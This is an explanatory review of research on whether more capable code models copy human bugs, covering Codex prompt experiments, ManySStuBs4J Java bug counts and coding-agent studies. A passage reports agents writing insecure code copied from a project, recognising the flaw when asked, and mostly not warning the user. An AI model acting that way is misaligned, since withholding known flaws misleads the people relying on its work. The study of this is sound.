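# Do More Capable Code Models Reproduce More or Fewer Human Bugs?

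## What it means for a code model to copy a bug

A code model is a language model that writes or completes computer programs. It learns from large collections of published code, which include human mistakes. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies of faulty machine-written programs and traced some of the faults to the training material. Public sources such as the code-hosting site GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow contain both ordinary bugs and security flaws.

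A human bug is an error that a human programmer is known to have made in real code. Researchers disagree about whether models reproduce more or fewer of these bugs as they become more capable, meaning as they solve programming tasks more often. A more capable model might copy the errors in its training data more faithfully, or it might write correct code where people made mistakes. Both predictions follow from how developers train these models.

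### How training ties a model to its data

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to generate a function or a whole file.

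The probabilities come first from pretraining. In this stage the model processes an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The quantity to minimise is the average of

$$-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})$$

where $x_{1:k}$ is the text so far, $x_{k+1}$ is the true next token, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives it. The penalty is zero when the true token had probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

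Suppose one stretch of code occurs 100 times in the data, followed by `<` 70 times and `<=` 30 times. A model that gives the two symbols probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty, or loss, of 0.61. A model that puts 0.99 on `<` has a loss of 1.39, because it is penalised heavily each of the 30 times `<=` occurs. The model that matches the frequencies has the lowest loss, whether or not `<=` is a bug. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) states the general result that minimising the loss is the same as minimising a standard measure of the difference between the model's distribution and that of the data.

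Real models only approach that ideal. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how closely, using Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and a public training set. He counted what followed each sampled string in the training data and compared the counts with the models' probabilities. The match was almost perfect for a fifth of the sample, and matches generally improved with model size and training compute. The best matches included frequently repeated code boilerplate. Strings that occurred only once or twice often matched very badly, because the models did not simply memorise the single continuation they had seen. A model's predictions should therefore clearly reflect a mistake that thousands of programmers make in the same context, but barely reflect a one-off slip in one repository.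 Izzo studied single tokens in models much less capable than frontier models, and a setup error affected the two largest, so the trend with size is least certain for those two.

Developers then apply post-training, which shapes how the finished model behaves. One form, supervised fine-tuning, continues next-token prediction on a smaller, selected set of examples, which changes the frequencies the model matches. Reinforcement learning scores whole outputs and shifts probability towards the ones that score well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints an OpenAI measurement that shows the effect. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers closely matched how often they were correct before reinforcement learning, and matched less closely afterwards. The paper also notes that pretrained models can replicate errors in their data,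 and that post-training removes some of these, such as common misconceptions. For code, the score often comes from automated tests. Such a reward discourages the bugs that the tests catch but does nothing directly about the rest, which may include most security flaws.

### Temperature and pass@k

Two settings of an experiment affect almost every number in this field. One is temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write it as a power:

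$$p_T(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely, and close to 0 the model nearly always produces the most probable token.

The other is the number of attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, together with HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with tests. They scored functional correctness: a program counts as correct if it passes the tests of what it is meant to do. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem passes. To estimate it, one generates $n$ programs per problem, with $n$ at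 least as large as $k$, counts the $c$ that pass, and averages over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ programs in which every program fails. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is $1-21/252$, or about 0.92. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

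The best temperature depends on $k$, the number of attempts. For a mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because a higher temperature gives more varied programs and only one of them has to work. The same model can therefore have very different bug rates at 0.2 and 0.8, because the two rates measure different things.

### Three meanings of "reproducing" a bug

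Studies of copied bugs measure at least three separate things.

**Verbatim reproduction** is output that matches a known human bug exactly, apart from spacing. To test for it, a researcher removes a line that a programmer later corrected, has the model fill the gap, and compares the result with both the buggy line and the fix. A match does not prove memorisation, since a model could easily produce a short line with a wrong comparison sign independently. Long exact copies seem to have been rare in early models. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which fewer than 0.1% of generated pieces of code matched the training data, and those that did were common expressions. But *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work in which memorisation grew with model size and with the number of duplicates in the data.

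In **context imitation**, a model writes worse code because the prompt contains flawed code. The new bug need not appear anywhere in the training data. Sloppy code tends to appear near more sloppy code, so a good predictor should assign a higher probability to buggy code after a buggy function. OpenAI's researchers found that Codex wrote worse programs when the prompt contained subtly buggy ones.

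A model can **write a common insecure pattern** in response to an ordinary request, even when the prompt has no flaw and there is no known bug to copy. It writes what many programmers would, for instance by pasting a visitor's input straight into a database command, which lets an attacker insert their own commands. Researchers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalogue of types of software weakness. The database flaw is CWE-89, SQL injection. Because a CWE number identifies a type of mistake, two programs can share one without having a line in common. A count of CWEs therefore measures how often a model writes insecure code, but not whether it learned to do so from people.

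The opposite of all three is correction: the right code at a place where human programmers wrote the bug.

### Why a better predictor might copy more errors

McKenzie and colleagues argue that a model can reach a low loss only by predicting bad text as well as good text, including reasoning mistakes. Larger models are better at predicting patterns in general, so they expect these models to be better at predicting undesirable patterns too.

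They ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models did worse, and one winner fits this argument. Models had to say whether a conclusion follows from statements such as "If John has a pet, then John has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog". It does follow that John has no pet, but people often get this form of inference wrong. In most model families, the small models scored near 100% and the large ones near zero. These scores exaggerate the change, because the right answer was always "yes", so a slight lean towards "no" could bring a model's score close to zero. GPT-4 later scored almost perfectly, so the imitation effect, if that is what it was, held over a range of model sizes and then went away.

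### Why a better predictor might average errors out

The argument that a model can correct human errors is that it learns from many people at once. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained models of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the online server Lichess, using only games by players rated below a set ceiling. The models saw only moves and results, not the rules. With a ceiling of 1000 or 1300 and a sampling temperature of 0.001, the model played at a rating of about 1500, higher than any player it learned from.

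An ideal predictor gives each move the average probability that the players would choose it in that position. Sampling at temperature 1 is then like picking a random player for each move, so the expected quality is the average quality of the players, which cannot exceed that of the best one. Lowering the temperature favors the moves that the players are most likely to choose. If each weak player blunders in a different way, no single blunder has a high probability, and the sound move is favored. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the gain came from a small number of positions where lowering the temperature made a large difference.

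The model with a ceiling of 1500 did not outperform the players whose games it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in that set, where players chose more similar moves and so left less individual error to cancel out.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the same idea using invented facts. They simulated 100 writers who each had only 20% of the facts right and made independent errors on the rest. A model trained on their texts answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer, but stayed close to the writers' own accuracy at temperature 1. Most statements in the data were false, but they were spread over many different wrong answers, so the correct answer was still the most common. The researchers add that real non-experts often share misconceptions, in which case choosing the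 most common answer does not help. Programmers seem to be a clear example of this, because they learn from the same tutorials and forum answers.

### What sampling does to a common error

An invented example shows how much hangs on this. Take a line of code that comes down to a single choice between a right and a wrong token, and a model that has learned the human frequencies exactly. If 70% of programmers write the line correctly, the model at temperature 1 writes the bug 30% of the time. At temperature 0.2 each probability is raised to the fifth power:

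$$\frac{0.3^5}{0.3^5+0.7^5}=\frac{0.00243}{0.1705}\approx 1.4\%$$

If only 30% of programmers write it correctly, the same calculation gives 98.6% bugs.

| Programmers who write the bug | Bugs at temperature 1 | At 0.8 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6.0% | 0.002% |
| 30% | 30% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 74.3% | 98.6% |

Rare errors disappear, while errors that most programmers make become nearly certain. On most lines, a model can therefore be far more reliable than the programmers whose code it learned from, but on a few it can be far less reliable. Those few seem to include lines vulnerable to log injection, where a program writes a user's text into its log without cleaning it, which allows forged entries.

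In real code, the formula applies to tokens rather than whole lines, a distinction that Karan and Du stress. How often a model reproduces a bug therefore depends partly on how the correct code is spelled. Say that 40% of programmers write one particular bug, and the other 60% write correct code in three equally common ways. If the three correct versions begin with different tokens, each has a 20% share against the bug's 40%, and at temperature 0.2 the bug appears 91% of the time. If they share a first token that the bug lacks, that token has a 60% share, and at the same temperature the bug appears 12% of the time.

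Better prediction can also undo the averaging. Suppose that the 30% error rate combines two kinds of file: careless ones, 40% of the total, where programmers get the line wrong 60% of the time, and careful ones, where they get it wrong 10% of the time. A weak model that cannot tell the files apart gives the bug a 30% probability in all of them and, at temperature 0.2, writes it in 1.4% of cases. A stronger model recognises the careless files, where the bug is the majority choice, and writes the bug in 88% of them but almost never in careful files. Its overall bug rate is about 35%, although its predictions are strictly better. This is an example of context imitation, and it shows that the two expectations do not really conflict, because the same model can average away errors in one kind of context and reproduce them in another.

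### Three ways to count

Even once we have the models' outputs, whether the more capable model copies more bugs depends on how we measure copying. A test might use 1,000 places in real projects where a programmer wrote a bug and someone later fixed it. A smaller and a larger model each fill in the missing line, first with the surrounding code as it was, including its flaws, and then after someone has cleaned that code up. The second run gives an idea of the best each model can do.

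| | Smaller model | Larger model | The larger model looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known bugs reproduced | 60 | 120 | worse |
| Known fixes reproduced | 30 | 150 | better |
| Bug-to-fix ratio | 2.0 | 0.8 | better |
| Fixes reproduced with clean surroundings | 40 | 300 | better |
| Shortfall from its best | 10 | 150 | worse |

The larger model copies twice as many bugs as the smaller one. But its bug-to-fix ratio, the number of known bugs reproduced divided by the number of known fixes reproduced at the same places, is clearly lower. Both counts rose because the larger model more often writes exactly what some human wrote, and the fixes rose faster. The larger model does worse on the shortfall, which is the share of fixes a model could have produced but didn't because the surrounding code was flawed. The shortfall is half for the larger model and a quarter for the smaller one.

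The number of bugs matters to someone who accepts suggestions without reading them. The ratio shows whether a model reproduces the buggy or the fixed version more often when it matches one of them, and it excludes the 910 and 730 lines that match neither. Some of those lines may be good code written differently, which is why Chen and colleagues preferred tests to text matching. The shortfall is the gap between what a model can do and what it does. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little fine-tuning would bring out the ability, so the shortfall can grow even while the code improves.

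Many experiments compare models by size (the number of parameters) or release date, but neither is the same as capability. A Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems at the first attempt, while GPT-J, a general model twenty times its size but trained on much less code, solved about 11%. Further fine-tuning on correct functions raised the largest Codex model's score from 28.8% to 37.7% without changing its size. McKenzie and colleagues compared models by training compute because it tracks performance better than parameter count does, but they warn that even compute can mislead when the models come from different families. Release date is an even less reliable measure. A newer model usually differs from an older one in its data and post-training as well as its size, so a change in bug rates cannot be attributed to any one of them.

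## Codex and prompts that contain subtle bugs

An early experiment on Codex is one reason to expect better code models to copy more errors. Chen and colleagues put buggy code in the prompt to test whether models of different sizes imitate their context.

The experiment used 158 HumanEval problems, each with a docstring (a description of what the function should do), a correct solution and tests. Thirty of these problems also had a solution with a subtle bug, written for the experiment. One function, for example, takes the names of two planets and returns the planets that orbit between them. The buggy version works only if the first planet is closer to the Sun. It handles Mercury and Uranus correctly, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus. Other bugs were off-by-one errors or single mistyped characters. Code like this often runs without an error message and gives a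 wrong answer.

Codex then attempted each of the 158 problems under three conditions: after three examples with correct solutions, after three with buggy solutions, and with no examples. The researchers drew the examples at random from the 30, excluding the problem being attempted. In some prompts they added a comment instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs. The temperature was 0.2. They used tests to check each program, so the results measure functional correctness, not how often Codex repeated a particular bug.

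Codex wrote worse programs when the examples in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and this gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Even with no examples, Codex wrote significantly worse code than it did after correct examples.

### Why OpenAI called this misalignment

Chen and colleagues treated the result as a failure of alignment. They call a model misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can output A and can distinguish cases where the user wants A from cases where the user wants B. Under this definition, a model that writes bad code because it can do no better is incompetent rather than misaligned.

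They took the score after correct examples as evidence of the first capability, since it showed that Codex could write code with fewer bugs. Their evidence for the second is weaker, because they only assumed, and did not test, that a developer could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction to write correct code. The assumption is plausible, but they need it to show that Codex meets half of the definition.

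"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" attributes the behaviour to next-token prediction. It predicts that Codex will follow confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, regardless of how well it can code, and will add some flaws even after fairly good prompts. Based on the trend with model size, it predicts that the problem will probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training.

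The researchers themselves raised the objection that the buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that Codex was not really capable of writing good code after seeing them, in which case the definition would not apply. They thought this was unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had chosen common kinds of bug. That is a fair reply for each bug on its own, but a file with three neatly documented functions, all subtly wrong, is probably much rarer. The experiment did not control for this with examples that were equally odd but correct.

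### A gap can grow without more imitation

McKenzie and colleagues point out that larger Codex models still wrote correct code more often after buggy examples than smaller ones did. Only their performance relative to bug-free prompts got worse. The gap in percentage points between buggy and bug-free prompts can widen simply because accuracy rises.

Suppose a small model solves 10% of problems after correct examples and 8% after buggy ones, while a large model solves 30% and 24%. The gap has tripled, from 2 points to 6, but both models lose a fifth of their correct solutions. If $p_c$ is the share solved with clean context and $p_b$ the share solved with buggy context, the two measures are

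$$\text{gap}=p_c-p_b \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{proportional loss}=\frac{p_c-p_b}{p_c}$$

Chen and colleagues based their claim on the gap, which better measures how much good code the user misses out on, as the definition of misalignment requires. The proportional loss better measures how strongly the bugs affect the model, because it accounts for how little a weak model has to lose. Chen and colleagues' result therefore supports the view that larger Codex models fell further short of their best, but it does not establish that these models had a stronger tendency to imitate bugs.

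### Insecure encryption settings

A second test in the same paper used prompts without flawed code. Chen and colleagues asked Codex models of several sizes to write code that sets up encryption, using five prompts for different software libraries. They generated about 30,000 samples and removed some that they expected to fail when run.

A result counted as clearly insecure if it used an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or used AES in ECB mode. RSA and AES are standard encryption methods, and ECB mode reveals patterns in the data because it encrypts identical blocks identically. Cryptographers agree that programmers should generally avoid both settings. Codex chose them in a significant fraction of cases, and the true rate of bad settings was probably higher, since the test looked for only these two mistakes.

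Model size made no clear difference over a tenfold range of parameters. Chen and colleagues suggested that this, too, was an alignment problem, because it was unclear whether the models were improving with scale. This argument is weaker than the one about buggy examples because the test had no condition in which Codex did better, so it gave no evidence that the models could have chosen secure settings. The test does show that a larger model could solve more programming problems without becoming noticeably better at choosing secure settings.

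### Finishing a program that already has a bug

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bugs in the program that the model had to finish, rather than in other functions as in the Codex experiment. They built two sets of problems. For the first, they took correct HumanEval solutions, changed one operator into its opposite (such as `+` into `-`), and cut the program off somewhere after the change. For the second, which contains human bugs, they used programming contest entries, pairing each rejected program with the same person's later accepted one, and gave the model the first half of either.

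The experiments used two families of open code models, CodeGen and InCoder. The table gives pass@1 for a smaller and a larger model in each family. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Bugs and model family | Parameters | Clean start | Buggy start | Gap in points | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed operator, CodeGen | 350M → 2B | 43.0% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 3.1% | 42.3 → 51.8 | 98% → 94% |
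| Changed operator, InCoder | 1B → 6B | 41.1% → 50.6% | 0.5% → 1.0% | 40.6 → 49.6 | 99% → 98% |
| Contest entries, CodeGen | 350M → 2B | 27.6% → 37.8% | 2.4% → 4.3% | 25.2 → 33.5 | 91% → 89% |
| Contest entries, InCoder | 1B → 6B | 24.1% → 32.3% | 1.2% → 1.8% | 22.9 → 30.5 | 95% → 94% |

In all four comparisons, the larger model has the bigger gap but a slightly smaller proportional loss, so whether larger models are affected more depends on the measure. All the models failed almost completely on the buggy prompts, and did worse than when they had only the problem description and little or no code to build on.

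These failures also look different from imitation. To imitate bugs, as Chen and colleagues suggest Codex does, a model has to detect them in some way. But when Dinh and colleagues inspected the output of the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model, they found that in 90% of cases its usual completions had not changed in response to the bug. In one problem, a function was supposed to add deposits and withdrawals to a bank balance, but the altered line subtracted them. A model that misses the change will finish the function as if the line were correct. Part of the failure was also built into the task, because the buggy line stayed in the program and the model could pass only by working around it, which it occasionally did.

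Running a separate repair model on the finished programs raised the larger CodeGen model's score on the changed-operator problems from 3.1% to 23.6%, but lowered its score on clean starts from 54.9% to 27.7%. A tool that always assumes the code has a bug can therefore do considerable harm when there is none.

### Swapped names in Python

Some of the evidence that larger code models do worse comes from a test that swaps the names of two built-in Python functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, for example, `print` measures length and `len` prints. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a line like this before 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then compared the probabilities that models assigned to each original function, which the swap had made wrong, and to a version that used the swapped names correctly.

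Every model in this comparison gave the wrong version the higher probability, so accuracy was zero at every size. The strength of this preference grew clearly with size in OPT and GPT-3, two families of general text models, and hardly changed in the CodeGen family. It weakened with size in the Codex family, but that trend is based on two models. The claim in the title therefore holds for some general models but not for the code models tested. In a separate test, chat models had to pick the correct version. Two Claude models did so 10–18% of the time, with the larger one more accurate, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stayed below 4%.

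The test provides little evidence about human bugs, since the programmers' original functions were correct until the researchers added the swap. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the result to patterns learned in training that are strong enough to override the prompt. This is almost the reverse of the Codex result, where the prompt had too much influence. Both results can be explained by the model writing what would usually come next in its training data.

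### Does the trend hold in newer models?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, models much more capable than Codex still write worse code when given flawed context. These experiments do not establish that the effect grows with capability. None of the studies below repeats the Codex experiment across different sizes of a modern model family, and those that compare sizes give mixed results.

The closest comparison by model size on a code task is in *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. One task, CRUXEval-I, gives a model a short Python function and an output, and asks for an input that would produce it. The researchers kept 211 problems of medium difficulty and put one or two wrong draft solutions from other attempts in the prompt, with an instruction to check them first. The table shows accuracy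 with no draft and with one wrong draft for three families of open models.

| Model family | Parameters | No draft | One wrong draft | Gap in points | Proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 20B → 120B | 61.3% → 89.2% | 42.4% → 81.0% | 19.0 → 8.2 | 31% → 9% |
| Qwen3 | 8B → 32B | 67.5% → 75.8% | 40.1% → 54.9% | 27.4 → 20.9 | 41% → 28% |
| Nemotron | 7B → 32B | 43.6% → 77.1% | 35.3% → 53.7% | 8.3 → 23.4 | 19% → 30% |

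In two families the larger model lost less on both measures, and in the third it lost more on both, so the choice between gap and proportional loss does not explain the disagreement. Cheng and colleagues tested the strongest commercial models only on competition mathematics, where a wrong draft had little effect on their scores. Across four problem sets, GPT-5's results ranged from a 1-point gain to a 6-point loss, while GPT-OSS-20B lost between 27 and 38 points. Each set had only 10 to 21 problems, but the difference is large and goes against the prediction that more capable models lose more.

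Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not solve the problem, and neither had the instruction to Codex. The draft also did more than confuse the models, since in a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers, their solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they had not.

Reasoning seems to matter here, although the evidence is inconsistent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, a task without code. They edited the record of each model's earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Among models that answered directly, this effect grew with size, as Chen and colleagues predicted. Reasoning models were unaffected. But the reasoning models that Cheng and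 colleagues tested were clearly affected, perhaps because a wrong solution to a hard problem suggests a plausible approach to follow, which a wrong total does not.

Chat models also do worse when the conversation contains a wrong solution to the problem. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each on 50 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench that it had failed at the first attempt. Accuracy fell by 36% on average when the conversation showed the model giving a wrong solution in five earlier turns, and by 45% when the user suggested one. The problems were chosen to be hard for the models, so the losses on ordinary work may well be different. Each model also had its own set of problems, so the results can't be used to compare stronger and weaker models.

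*Comment Traps* (2025) reports that GitHub Copilot and Cursor wrote more defective code when the surrounding file contained commented-out defective code. The assistants copied these defects and also completed partial ones. Explicitly telling them to ignore the commented-out code reduced defects by at most 21.84%.

*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, reports a contrary result from an experiment with 200 functions that had known vulnerabilities. Models shown the corrected version of a function as an example reproduced vulnerabilities no less often than models shown the vulnerable version. A single bad example may therefore not be enough to make a modern model write vulnerable code more often, at least when nothing else in the task points towards it.

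### Coding agents that copy from the codebase

A coding agent is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits a codebase over many steps. It finds much of its own context, so it may pick out the flawed code that most resembles its task. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this leads agents to repeat security flaws.

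The experiment used 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once left a memory-safety flaw, such as a missing check that data fits the space reserved for it. The code at each place was removed, and an agent was asked to write it again from a short description. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. An attempt succeeded if the project could be built and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer triggered it. This measures security at one known weak point and does not fully test whether the new code works.

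All five agents did much worse when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points and 35.4 on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91% to 42%. The researchers deliberately picked places with similar code nearby, so these figures do not show how often agents copy flaws in everyday work. All five agents were frontier models, so the experiment shows that their high capability did not remove the effect, but not whether the effect grows or shrinks as models become more capable.

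The wording of the request changed the size of the gap. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap widened to between 39 and 55 points. A warning not to bring in bugs from existing code and a general reminder about security each narrowed the gap for every agent, but gaps of 11 to 32 points remained.

In a second experiment, three of the agents wrote new web services in a folder that already held unrelated services. The effect was much smaller, probably because the agents didn't need to read the existing code. Compared with an empty folder, insecure existing services lowered the share of correct and secure programs by 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 1.4 to 9 points.

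Sun and colleagues also used this setting to test the objection that bad code simply confuses a model. They filled the folder with services containing types of flaws that did not apply to the new service. The effect was small and inconsistent, even when they told the agents to follow the existing style. If poor code in general confused the agents, these flaws should have done harm too. The agents seem instead to copy particular patterns that fit the task. This result is stronger evidence of imitation than anything in the Codex experiment.

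The study also gives a firmer basis for applying the definition of misalignment. The agents' scores with secure surrounding code show that they could write the safe version. To test whether they could recognise the unsafe one, Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents, after they had written vulnerable code, whether it contained any bugs. They identified the specific flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. When asked separately why they had written the code that way, they cited similar, equally vulnerable code in the project at least 75% of the time. These explanations may not reflect the actual cause, but they fit the experimental results. Unless asked about bugs, the agents rarely mentioned the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user of the possible flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable programs and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three agents never did.

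## Single-statement Java bugs across nine models

The experiments with flawed prompts show that bad context makes a model's code worse. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) instead measured how often models reproduce known human bugs exactly. They collected 16,899 places in Java projects where a programmer had written a bug and someone had later fixed it. They gave nine models the code before each bug and checked whether what the model wrote next matched the bug, the fix or neither. Their main measure is the bug-to-fix ratio.

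### Where the bugs came from

The cases come from ManySStuBs4J, a public collection of "simple, stupid bugs". Karampatsis and Sutton (2019), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, built it from the histories of 1,000 popular open-source Java projects. Each history is a series of commits, which are saved changes with short messages describing them. They selected commits whose messages contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error", kept those that changed only single statements, and dropped changes that merely renamed something, which left 153,652 fixes.

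A program then checked the code before and after each fix against 16 templates of common mistakes, such as using the wrong variable or number, swapping two arguments, confusing two comparison operators, or leaving a condition out of an `if` statement. About a third of the fixes matched a template. The collection lists 63,923 bugs, counting a bug twice if it fits two templates.

Such bugs are easy to correct but hard to find. The code compiles with or without them, and SpotBugs, a popular bug-finding tool, raised a warning on only about 12% of the affected lines. A small share of the labeled bugs may be ordinary changes, since the keyword method was right for 94% of the 100 commits that Karampatsis and Sutton checked.

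One case comes from a drawing routine, where the model receives the code up to `if (` and has to write the condition:

```java
paintBorder.top >= 1   // the bug
paintBorder.top > 1    // the fix
```

The two versions differ by one character and behave differently only when the value is 1. The lines just before the condition do not show which version is right, so a model has to rely on what programmers usually write or on clues earlier in the file.

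### From 63,923 bugs to 16,899 test cases

A fair test has to give the model an equal chance of writing the bug or the fix. Many commits in ManySStuBs4J also changed other parts of the file, and the code before the bug can then bias the model towards one or the other. For example, if a variable exists only in the buggy version of the file, a prompt that contains it makes the model more likely to write the buggy line. Jesse and colleagues therefore removed every bug whose fix came with other changes, which left 34,595. They then removed duplicates with the same preceding code, bug and fix, which left 16,899.

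Each model continued the code for 64 tokens, enough for almost all of the bugs, whose median length is 25 tokens. A completion counted as a match only if it contained the entire known bug or the entire known fix, ignoring spaces and formatting. The researchers used only each model's top completion for each case, so the results are little evidence of what the same models would write at a high temperature.

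### Bugs and fixes by model size

The nine models belong to three families. PolyCoder was trained mainly on C, C++ and Java, while CodeGen and Codex were trained mainly on Python. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of the two Codex models, Cushman and Davinci, so the sizes given for them are estimates from earlier work.

| Model | Parameters | Bugs reproduced | Fixes reproduced | Neither | Bug-to-fix ratio |
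|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyCoder | 160M | 3,429 | 1,635 | 11,835 | 2.10 |
| PolyCoder | 400M | 3,672 | 1,852 | 11,375 | 1.98 |
| PolyCoder | 2.6B | 3,924 | 2,096 | 10,879 | 1.87 |
| CodeGen | 350M | 3,709 | 1,911 | 11,279 | 1.94 |
| CodeGen | 2B | 4,102 | 2,756 | 10,041 | 1.49 |
| CodeGen | 6B | 4,168 | 2,944 | 9,787 | 1.42 |
| CodeGen | 16B | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| Codex Cushman | about 12B | 3,775 | 1,833 | 11,291 | 2.06 |
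| Codex Davinci | about 175B | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |

All nine models reproduced more bugs than fixes, and within each family the larger models reproduced more of both. CodeGen shows most clearly why the choice of measure matters. From its smallest model to its largest, the number of bugs reproduced rose by 16%, from 3,709 to 4,299. But the number of fixes, where the model wrote the correct line, rose by 72%, from 1,911 (11.3% of cases) to 3,296 (19.5%), so the ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.94 to 1.30.

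When both counts rise, the change in the ratio depends on how the additional matches divide between bugs and fixes. If a model reproduces $B$ bugs and $F$ fixes, and a larger one reproduces $\Delta B$ more bugs and $\Delta F$ more fixes, then

$$\frac{B+\Delta B}{F+\Delta F}<\frac{B}{F}\quad\text{exactly when}\quad\frac{\Delta B}{\Delta F}<\frac{B}{F}$$

The ratio can therefore improve even when most of the additional matches are bugs, as the differences between the smallest and largest model in each family show:

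| Family | Additional bugs | Additional fixes | Additional bugs per additional fix | Change in overall ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 590 | 1,385 | 0.43 | 1.94 → 1.30 |
| PolyCoder | 495 | 461 | 1.07 | 2.10 → 1.87 |
| Codex | 677 | 434 | 1.56 | 2.06 → 1.96 |

The larger model gained clearly more fixes than bugs only in CodeGen. In PolyCoder the gains were almost equal. In Codex the larger model gained three bugs for every two fixes, but its overall ratio of bugs to fixes still fell slightly because the smaller model's ratio was even higher. Someone who accepts every suggestion would get more known bugs from the larger model in all three families.

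The Codex result is odd. Davinci has perhaps 14 times as many parameters as Cushman and could use up to 8,000 tokens of preceding code, compared with 2,048 for every other model, but its ratio stayed near 2. The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model did much better. Jesse and colleagues say both Codex models performed surprisingly poorly and suggest that they may be repeating bugs from their training data, which OpenAI has not released. The amount of Java in the training data doesn't obviously explain the result, because Java made up a larger share of PolyCoder's data than of CodeGen's, and PolyCoder still had the higher ratio. The Davinci figure is also possibly wrong, since it conflicts with other numbers in the study that bear on the comment experiment below.

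### Completions that match neither version

Between 55% and 70% of the completions matched neither the bug nor the fix. If many of these were correct code in a different form, the table would understate how often the models wrote correct code. In one case, Codex wrote 1 where the fix used a named constant set to 1, which is equally correct but does not match as text.

The researchers inspected 401 unmatched completions from the best model in each family to see how many were equivalent to the fix or the bug. Between 5% and 7% were equivalent to the fix, between 2% and 4% were equivalent to the bug, and about 90% were wrong in other ways.

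Applying these shares to all the unmatched completions lowers the ratio of bugs to fixes to about 1.15 for the largest CodeGen model, 1.66 for the largest PolyCoder model and 1.75 for Davinci. These corrections are rough, because the three people who judged the Codex sample agreed only moderately. But they suggest that bugs still outnumber fixes, by a somewhat smaller margin than exact matching shows. The task was also difficult for the largest CodeGen model, which wrote a correct line in fewer than a quarter of cases even when equivalent code was counted as correct. Most of its errors were not the human bug.

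### Bugs that stayed in the code for longer

Jesse and colleagues also measured how long each bug had lasted in its original project by counting the commits between the one that introduced it and the one that fixed it. The median was 265 commits where Codex reproduced the bug, 106 where it reproduced the fix, and 121 where it matched neither.

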